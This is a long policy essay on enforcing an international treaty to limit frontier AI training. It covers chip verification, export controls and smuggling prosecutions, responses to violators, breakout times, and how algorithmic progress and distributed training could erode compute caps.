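Above all, the 95% applies only to chips on the inspectors' list. Suppose a country has a million chips, declares 980,000 and hides 20,000. Inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong, while the hidden ones passed 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheat will generally choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it. Better checks on declared chips would therefore make secret sites more attractive.

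### Telling training from inference

Enforcing a treaty that bans training but allows people to use existing models requires distinguishing the two. A small group of chips can answer users' questions by itself, while the chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to one model. The difference shows up in power use and network traffic, but Baker and colleagues consider these overall patterns too coarse to show whether a particular kind of training broke the rules. Modern training is harder to distinguish from use because models now learn partly by attempting problems many times, and each attempt is inference, the same process that answers users' questions.

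Inspectors could instead restrict the network by dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, blocking fast links between the groups, and letting users' questions and answers through a monitored connection. Some information might still leak between groups, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that small leaks are tolerable. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take over three years, so the groups could not usefully train a large model together. Each group could still train on its own, but 100 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

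Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the answers. If a company says an approved model produced them, that model should give nearly the same answers on the inspectors' chips. Tiny differences in how chips round numbers can change the output, so engineers still have to make the comparison reliable.

The AI Futures Project would begin with checks that allow only inference and add checks on training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the first kind. Checking that training stays within limits is harder, but it would let some training continue. Inference-only checks suit a complete halt, but Amodei's slowdown and the MIRI draft, which permits some smaller runs, both need inspectors who can supervise training.

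*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method for a slowdown in which each company would log how it used its chips and publish the share that went to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen accept that ordinary logs would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in eight months or pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 hours. That error might be acceptable in an agreement to slow down, but it is far too large for a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

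### What could be ready, and when

The technical checks are not ready to deploy. David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This seems right, because inspectors can confirm with a power meter that a building is off. The technical checks, once ready, would mainly let owners turn it back on.

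Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment in *Plan A* would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at several billion dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. For a site as expensive as Colossus 2, that percentage would come to between $36 million and $360 million. Leaving the chips switched off would cost far more.

The lead time is more doubtful. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance, but they expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The funding they list is small, at $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related work in 2025. According to a list of further work on *Plan A*, parts of the inference-only equipment are now in progress. One or two years might be enough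 for a first version, but rivals would also want time to try to break it, and would have to manufacture and install it in every large data centre.

### Trials that would settle the question

Governments can test most of these methods before there is a treaty. In a useful first test, one team would try to hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, either set up for the test or already existing but unknown to the searchers. Another team would look for them using the satellite images, electricity records and legal powers of a treaty inspectorate. If the searchers found all of 30 hidden sites of a given size, they could be about 95% confident of missing fewer than one in ten. If they kept missing sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a limit that depends on finding clusters of 17 would be very hard to enforce.

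A chip count would be easier to arrange. Nvidia or Google could give auditors its complete shipping records for one year, and the auditors would try to find every chip. If they accounted for 98.5%, the AI Futures Project's estimate would look sound, at least for countries that cooperate. If they accounted for about 95%, a much larger secret project could be hidden. A count in China would be more informative, but the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

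To test the monitoring of declared chips, a company could let inspectors fit their devices to one working data centre. A separate team would run both permitted and forbidden jobs and try to disguise the forbidden ones. The inspectors would report how many they caught, how many false alarms they raised, how much the devices slowed the chips, and whether any secrets leaked. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilots like this, then having the best security teams available attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them. American and Chinese engineers would eventually have to try to break the same device, since neither government is likely to trust one that only the other has tested.

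## What could be done about violators and states that do not sign?

After inspectors find a forbidden training run, someone still has to stop it, and how hard that is depends on who is responsible. A member that cheats in secret still claims to accept the rules, so other governments can demand access, and it may back down before they prove anything. A member that leaves openly already has chips and trained staff, so the difficulty depends on how fast it can use them. A state that never joined has made no commitment, but unless it is the United States or China, it probably has few chips and would have to buy more from members.

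### The ladder of responses

The responses in the MIRI draft escalate from diplomacy to military attack. The sequence below combines measures from its articles on disputes, trade and "protective actions".

| Step | Measures |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy | A complaint, which the accused state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days, then an inspection |
| Pressure | Trade sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council |
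| Denial | No sales of AI chips or chipmaking machines, and an order to give up existing hardware |
| Disruption | Cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips |
| Attack | Military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort |

Denial mainly targets states outside the treaty, but the If Anyone Builds It text also restricts trade between members. A sale of chipmaking machines between members would require an assessment of whether the buyer might leave the treaty. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which dates from about 2011. Non-members could therefore have trouble buying chips for phones and cars, which would give them a strong reason to join.

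The draft by Scher and colleagues lets any member take protective actions on its own if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build ASI. The acting member must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the treaty or that its attack on someone else was unjustified. If one of them cheated, the other would have to act alone or do nothing.

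The legal basis for an attack is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members could perhaps consent to such strikes in advance, but lawfully attacking a state that never joined would probably require the approval of the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it.

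### Bombing a data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew wide attention to the last step, military force, in a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that states should track every AI chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

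Critics objected that Yudkowsky would risk a catastrophe that everyone knows is possible in order to prevent one that might never happen. They also warned that intelligence about a secret project could be wrong, and that talk of airstrikes might encourage individuals to attack AI companies. Yudkowsky replied that he opposed violence by individuals. He said he meant force that governments would use under published rules, and that any country could avoid by not building the data centre.

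Much of this dispute depends on probabilities. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, or ten million expected deaths. If the data centre has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, leaving it alone means 80 million expected deaths, and the strike looks justified. If the chance is 0.01%, the figure is 800,000, and the strike looks reckless. Nobody can measure either probability, and experts usually estimate the total risk from AI, which is much larger than the risk from one data centre.

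Supporters also say that every treaty depends on some threat. Countries have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention airstrikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat unstated, as similar agreements often do. They included it because they think a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit how states use force.

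This is a fair defence of writing the threat down, but the threat does not have to be military. For the ozone treaty, the threat of losing trade was enough. Military threats are also believable mainly against weaker states. A strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, so between the superpowers a clause threatening force adds little to the standoff that supporters of deterrence already expect.

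Data centres are easier to disable than buried uranium plants, since they are large, fixed and dependent on outside power. But a strike has to come before the training run ends, because afterwards the developer can copy the model elsewhere. That could leave governments only weeks to check their evidence, negotiate and decide whether to strike.

### American export controls as a test of denial

Denying chips is the step with the most recent evidence. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It still bars sales of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers. It has allowed sales of the older H200 since December 2025, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

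A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance across one data centre or a linked group. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so Chinese customers can use about 760 H100s before the rule applies.

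A threshold of 760 H100s may be sensible for slowing Chinese developers, since that many chips would need more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But they could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days. Data centres already above the 760-chip threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might end up in China. Most buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

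American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and lifted the restriction in July. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the November rule came out as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. A treaty would need steadier rules, because a holdout that expects a ban to end soon has little reason to join.

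### How many chips get through

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling and combined them. One started with reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other with the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. Older estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's ranges.

| Year | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate | Epoch AI's 90% range |
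|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's best guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a middle estimate of 10%.

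Epoch AI's total of about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 was only around 3% of the world's stock. That is a reasonable result for a policy meant to keep China behind, but it would be a very bad one for a treaty that forbids anyone to hold more than 16 H100-equivalents in secret. Used together, the smuggled chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks.

### Prosecutions

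Prosecutors in several countries have brought cases, and the alleged amounts have grown.

| Case | Stage | Alleged amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Guilty plea, 2025 | 1,776 H100-equivalents |
| ALX Solutions, California | Charges, 2025 | About 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Charges, 2025 | 400 older chips, equal to 126 |
| Aperia, Singapore | Chief executive pleaded not guilty | About 10,000 |
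| Supermicro, United States | Co-founder charged, March 2026 | About 141,000, worth $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia manager and eight others, Taiwan | Charges, August 2026 | 130 servers |
| Technology company owner, California | Arrest, October 2026 | Servers worth over $300 million |

Most of these are allegations that no court has tested. The Supermicro indictment states that $510 million of servers reached China, and other passages in it suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the Taiwanese case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the latest California arrest.

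The smallest case in the table, 400 old chips, is a minor loss under export controls. It would matter more under a treaty like the MIRI draft, because those chips have about eight times the computing power that the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored.

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

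*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after the lawyer's intervention. The lawyer had contacted the investigators in August 2025, before the audit, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) notes that no charges were public by 1 December and that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. It also reports the Commerce Department's statement that it acted "strictly by the book".

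Chip companies have a conflict of interest when they check their own customers, whatever the truth about Megaspeed. Grunewald points out that in most alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear business use for. In the Supermicro case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 MW of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred MW. Treaty inspectors who tracked every chip to its installation should notice a discrepancy that large.

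### Renting instead of smuggling

Megaspeed rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Before the November rule, such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The new rule closes much of this gap in principle, but it depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. A treaty that denied chips to non-members would need the same kind of rule for rented chips, with a much lower threshold.

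### Have the controls slowed China?

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate committee that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably made about 100 times as many. China has plenty of electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, so without the controls it could probably have built far more large data centres.

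Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, but the hardware gap is real. The gap in models is smaller, with the best Chinese ones still only about three to eight months behind. Denying a country chips seems to limit its supply much more than it limits what its researchers can do with the chips they have.

Controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than controls on chips. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than a server because it fills dozens of shipping containers and needs specialists to install and maintain it. Chhabra said that without these machines, China was struggling to mass-produce chips at 7 nanometres or better. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built their own prototype, but that it had not yet made a working chip.

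Controls also give the target a reason to make its own chips. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 chip in July 2025, China began restricting imports of it. A large country that expects a long ban may accept several years of worse chips while it develops its own. Few other countries have the resources to do this.

### What changes if China joins

American investigators now enforce chip export controls against buyers in China, a country that wants the chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. If China joined a treaty, its police would have to arrest those dealers, inspectors would track Huawei's chips from the factory, and Chinese buyers, the largest group of customers for smuggled chips, would lose their government's protection.

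The remaining holdouts would be much weaker than the United States and China. No other country has a developer close to the frontier or a complete chip supply chain. To build a large data centre, a holdout would have to get thousands of registered chips past American and Chinese intelligence services working towards the same goal. Small-scale smuggling would still be possible, but a project the size of Colossus 2 should be very hard to equip.

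China could sign a treaty and still cheat. If its government quietly tolerated smugglers, the other members would face roughly the same smuggling problem as the United States does now, but they would have stopped their own frontier training. The United States could also sign and cheat, and it has far more chips to hide.

### What happened to past violators

Several older agreements show what states have done about cheats, leavers and holdouts.

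| Country or group | What it did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections after a lost war, then bombing | Programme ended |
| North Korea | Cheated, then left the same treaty | Sanctions | Nuclear weapons |
| Iran | Hid nuclear sites while a member | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal, airstrikes | No known weapon |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Never joined | Trade limits, some temporary sanctions | Nuclear weapons |
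| Soviet Union | Cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention | No penalty | Programme continued for years |
| Holdouts from the Montreal Protocol | Had not yet joined | Threat of lost trade, offers of money | Every country joined |

Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The outside world learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, which began over its invasion of Kuwait. UN inspectors then destroyed what they found, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed them. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded, largely because it believed Iraq still had forbidden weapons, but it found none.

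Bombing can also make a government more determined. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret nuclear effort. A country whose data centre was bombed might put its next one underground.

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but they did not stop the weapons programme. A military attack was always dangerous because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. India never signed the treaty, and the penalties it faced did not last either. Within about three years, the United States lifted most of the sanctions it had imposed over India's 1998 tests, and in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India.

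The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for a treaty between superpowers. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The convention had no inspectors, and complaints went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Defectors later revealed much of the programme, and Russia admitted it in 1992. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors and protects whistleblowers, but it too allows a veto.

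The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging case. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund set up a few years later helped poorer members switch to substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade limits were crucial, because staying out became more costly as more countries joined.

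The protocol also survived secret cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again. Enforcement was much easier than in the Soviet case because the cheats were companies that their own government had no strong wish to protect.

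A trade ban should work at least as well for AI chips as for ozone-depleting chemicals, because fewer companies make the chips. But industry had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, while a state that wants superintelligence has no substitute for frontier AI. Trade limits will probably persuade countries that mainly want to use AI, but do less to stop a country that thinks its security depends on building it.

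### Breakout time

Sanctions and negotiations take time. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Iran did not accept strict limits until 2015. That year's deal cut Iran's centrifuges by about two-thirds and its enriched uranium by about 98%. The cuts were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2024 American officials estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

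The same idea works for AI, with chips in place of centrifuges. A rough minimum is:

Breakout time = size of the forbidden run ÷ (number of chips × operations each completes per second)

An H100 at 40% utilisation completes about 4×10^14 operations a second. Nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, so the table covers runs with twice and 20 times the compute of Grok 4.

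| H100-equivalents a leaver keeps | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 years | 80 years |
| 80,000 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Real projects would take longer, because developers need to run experiments and some attempts fail. Better methods would shorten these times. The Iran deal aimed to give the world a year of warning. To give the same warning before a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a treaty would have to limit each country to about 80,000 H100-equivalents that it could quickly turn to training, one-eighteenth of the number in Colossus 2.

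The MIRI draft's procedures are fast for a treaty but slow compared with the speed at which a large site can train a model. If a dispute over Colossus 2 took a week, with five days for an explanation and two for an inspection, the site could complete about 70% of another training run the size of Grok 4's in that time. Members would therefore need to be able to stop the chips before resolving the dispute.

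If a departing state gives up its large clusters during the draft's 12-month notice period, its breakout time rises from weeks to years. If it refuses, as North Korea probably would have, the notice period is of little use. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could go further by installing switches that let each shut down the other's chips, making chips that need regular approval from several countries, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Any of these would give members far more warning, but each superpower would have to let others switch off part of its economy.

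A notice period long enough to restrain a state that wants to leave may also be too long for members that need to respond to a holdout. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a holdout that was far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The paper places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so even four months would be fairly short by comparison.

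This conflict matters less if the treaty can keep chips away from holdouts. Inspectors can count and seize chips, as they can uranium, because both are physical, but they can't do this with a trained model. After the airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors could not verify where its highly enriched uranium was. A model is even easier to move, and a state needs only one surviving copy to keep using it.

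### How to tell whether enforcement works

The November export rule will provide some evidence during 2027 of how well chip controls can be enforced. Smuggled chips in China have sold for up to about twice the manufacturer's price. If enforcement improves, that premium should rise and Chinese companies should rent fewer chips in Malaysia and Thailand. If the premium stays low while legal sales remain small, smuggled chips are probably still reaching China. A fall in demand could also lower the price, so researchers would need to check how much computing power Chinese developers have.

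Investigators could also estimate how much smuggling they miss. Suppose one team finds 40 illegal shipments, another working independently finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's shipments, so if all shipments are equally easy to find, its 30 are about half of the total, which would be about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). If only two appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 600. Some shipments are harder to find than others, so the true number would probably be higher, but the estimate would still be better than a guess anywhere between 10% and 80%.

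The United States and China could test cooperation on a small scale by jointly blocking AI chip shipments to one country that neither wants to have them. If several thousand chips still arrived, that would suggest that denying chips works poorly even when both superpowers enforce it. They could also hold unannounced drills at large data centres to measure how long inspectors take to shut one down without the owner's help. A few hours would be fast enough for most of the cases in the table, but several weeks would not.

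No trial can show whether a president would bomb a foreign data centre, or whether either superpower would accept a penalty for its own cheating. The nuclear record suggests that governments will attack weaker states but avoid attacking strong ones. Supporters of a treaty would have a much better case against the Soviet precedent if the United States or China accepted an inspection on its own territory that it could not veto.

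## How long would a limit on computing power hold?

Even if every government complied with a treaty, a fixed limit on training compute would weaken as algorithmic progress let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Much of what is called algorithmic progress probably comes from better training data.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test score and track how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold a year.

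*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so it fell nearly threefold each year. The 95% range for the halving time was five to 14 months, or a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year. Scher's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averages the results. He expects about 20-fold, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

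The ranges are wide because developers seldom publish their training compute and models soon reach the top scores on most tests. One critic told Scher that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had made later ones look too efficient. Scher removed the two models and still got estimates of 16-fold or 44-fold. The number is very uncertain, but threefold now looks low for recent models.

Scher measures how quickly developers can catch up with what somebody has already achieved. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but this method does little to help a small model surpass the larger one.

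Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest test score fell 50-fold in roughly two years. But at the frontier, greater training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Training runs that stay within a compute limit may therefore match existing models quite soon but take much longer to surpass them.

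### What happens to a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a small run can match a larger one after:

Years = log(larger run ÷ smaller run) ÷ log(*g*)

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match R1 after about 1.3 years, or by spring 2026. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, complete about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% use. Methods would be good enough to match R1 with that much computing after about 2.7 years, and the run itself would take another year.

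The table gives the same waiting times for other rates. The two slowest might apply if a limit on compute also slowed research.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^24 run matches R1 | 16 H100s running for a year match R1 | 10^24 run matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 15 years | 33 years | 69 years |
| 1.7-fold | 2.5 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| Threefold | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 5.7 years |
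| Tenfold | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

These figures assume that progress is steady and that new methods help small runs as much as large ones. They also treat equal test scores as equal capability, which overrates newer models because developers increasingly train for the tests.

A model as good as R1 would not be a new danger, since anyone can already download R1. But the training run needed to produce the first dangerous model also shrinks as methods improve. The MIRI draft assumes the methods of August 2025. Sixteen months of threefold yearly progress since then would have made a run of 10^24 FLOP as good as one of about 4×10^24 FLOP with the older methods. With tenfold yearly progress, the equivalent would be about 2×10^25 FLOP.

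### Would a cap also slow research?

Some improvements help large runs far more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

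The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about eight times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency from all improvements combined. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

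If most progress is like this, much of the measured gain came from building larger models and would stop under a cap. Developers might also miss good ideas whose benefits appear only in large runs. The gains that did not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold in 11 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) converts this to 0.09 on a natural-log scale, or about 9% a year, the slowest rate in the table.

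But 9% a year is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models, extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger, and did not test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a long-term limit, they might concentrate on small runs.

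An earlier MIRI paper also suggests that research would continue. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. About half needed no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. The MIRI draft's limits are looser than both.

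Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and some later work showing that an idea still helped at scale. The compute used to develop a typical improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap would then restrict research more than it would have in the past. A strict cap would probably slow algorithmic progress substantially without stopping it. If progress slowed from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the limit would last twice as long.

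### Many small sites

Developers could also evade a limit by spreading one training run over many sites. Five clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to go unmonitored, could together pass 10^24 FLOP in a year. The chips would cost about $2.5 million. The MIRI draft would ban such a run, but inspectors would have to notice that the five sites were connected.

Repeating Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 2,500 such clusters, or 40,000 chips, and somebody would probably notice a purchase that large. After two years of tenfold annual progress, 25 clusters would be enough.

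These numbers assume that slow links between sites cause no delay. The public internet is too slow for the constant updates of a normal run, but newer methods, such as DiLoCo, let each site train by itself for a while before it shares its updates. In late 2024 Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers in several countries. That run took roughly 6×10^22 FLOP, which is well above the MIRI draft's reporting level, but the method has not been shown to work at the frontier.

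Barnett suggests several responses. A treaty could allow fewer chips in an unmonitored cluster, or limit the cluster's memory, which would make large models harder to train there. Internet providers could look for the traffic such a run produces, although a skilled group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for these projects directly.

### Better results from existing models

Developers can improve a model after its main training, or let it work for longer on each question. Reasoning models do both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that this gives about the same benefit as using ten times more compute in the main training stage, though reasoning models cost much more to run. The newer Qwen model in Scher's comparison was a reasoning model, and it wrote much longer answers than the older one. This made it more expensive to use, which offset part of the apparent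 saving in training.

The MIRI draft bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, but 16 unmonitored H100 chips could reach that limit in about six months. Smaller amounts of further training can also improve a model. Epoch AI cites a 2023 study in which individual improvements made after the main training stage usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by five to 30. A developer violating the treaty could therefore gain more by improving a strong open-weight model than by training a new one.

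A dangerous result that needs a great deal of inference is easier to control, because the work would have to run on a large, monitored cluster. But Scher cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If an existing model could do something dangerous for that price, a limit on training would not prevent it.

### AI systems that do the research

AI now does part of the work that produces algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports one sign of this in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors added a very demanding piece of work on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later.

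Tadepalli studied whether AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. A treaty that froze the stock of chips but let people keep running existing models would create a similar situation. For progress to accelerate, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold everything up. Each chip must also produce more and more AI research, because the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks.

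Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above one, meaning that doubling total research effort more than doubles the result. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for research per chip. Both ratios were above one in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. His model leaves out the possibility that researchers run short of compute for experiments, as they well might under a cap. Epoch AI also lists a July 2026 report arguing that millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide and combine their work.

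If automated research did grow rapidly, every waiting time in the table would be too long, and much of the research would fall outside rules aimed at human scientists.

### The argument for limiting research

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons why a treaty needs one. Steady research progress would reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller collections of them, until ordinary home computers were enough. A sudden advance could do the same with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual pace. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute from the start.

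The draft lets the treaty's technical body redefine restricted research as the science changes. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues would begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Governments would police the rules by tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scientists who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

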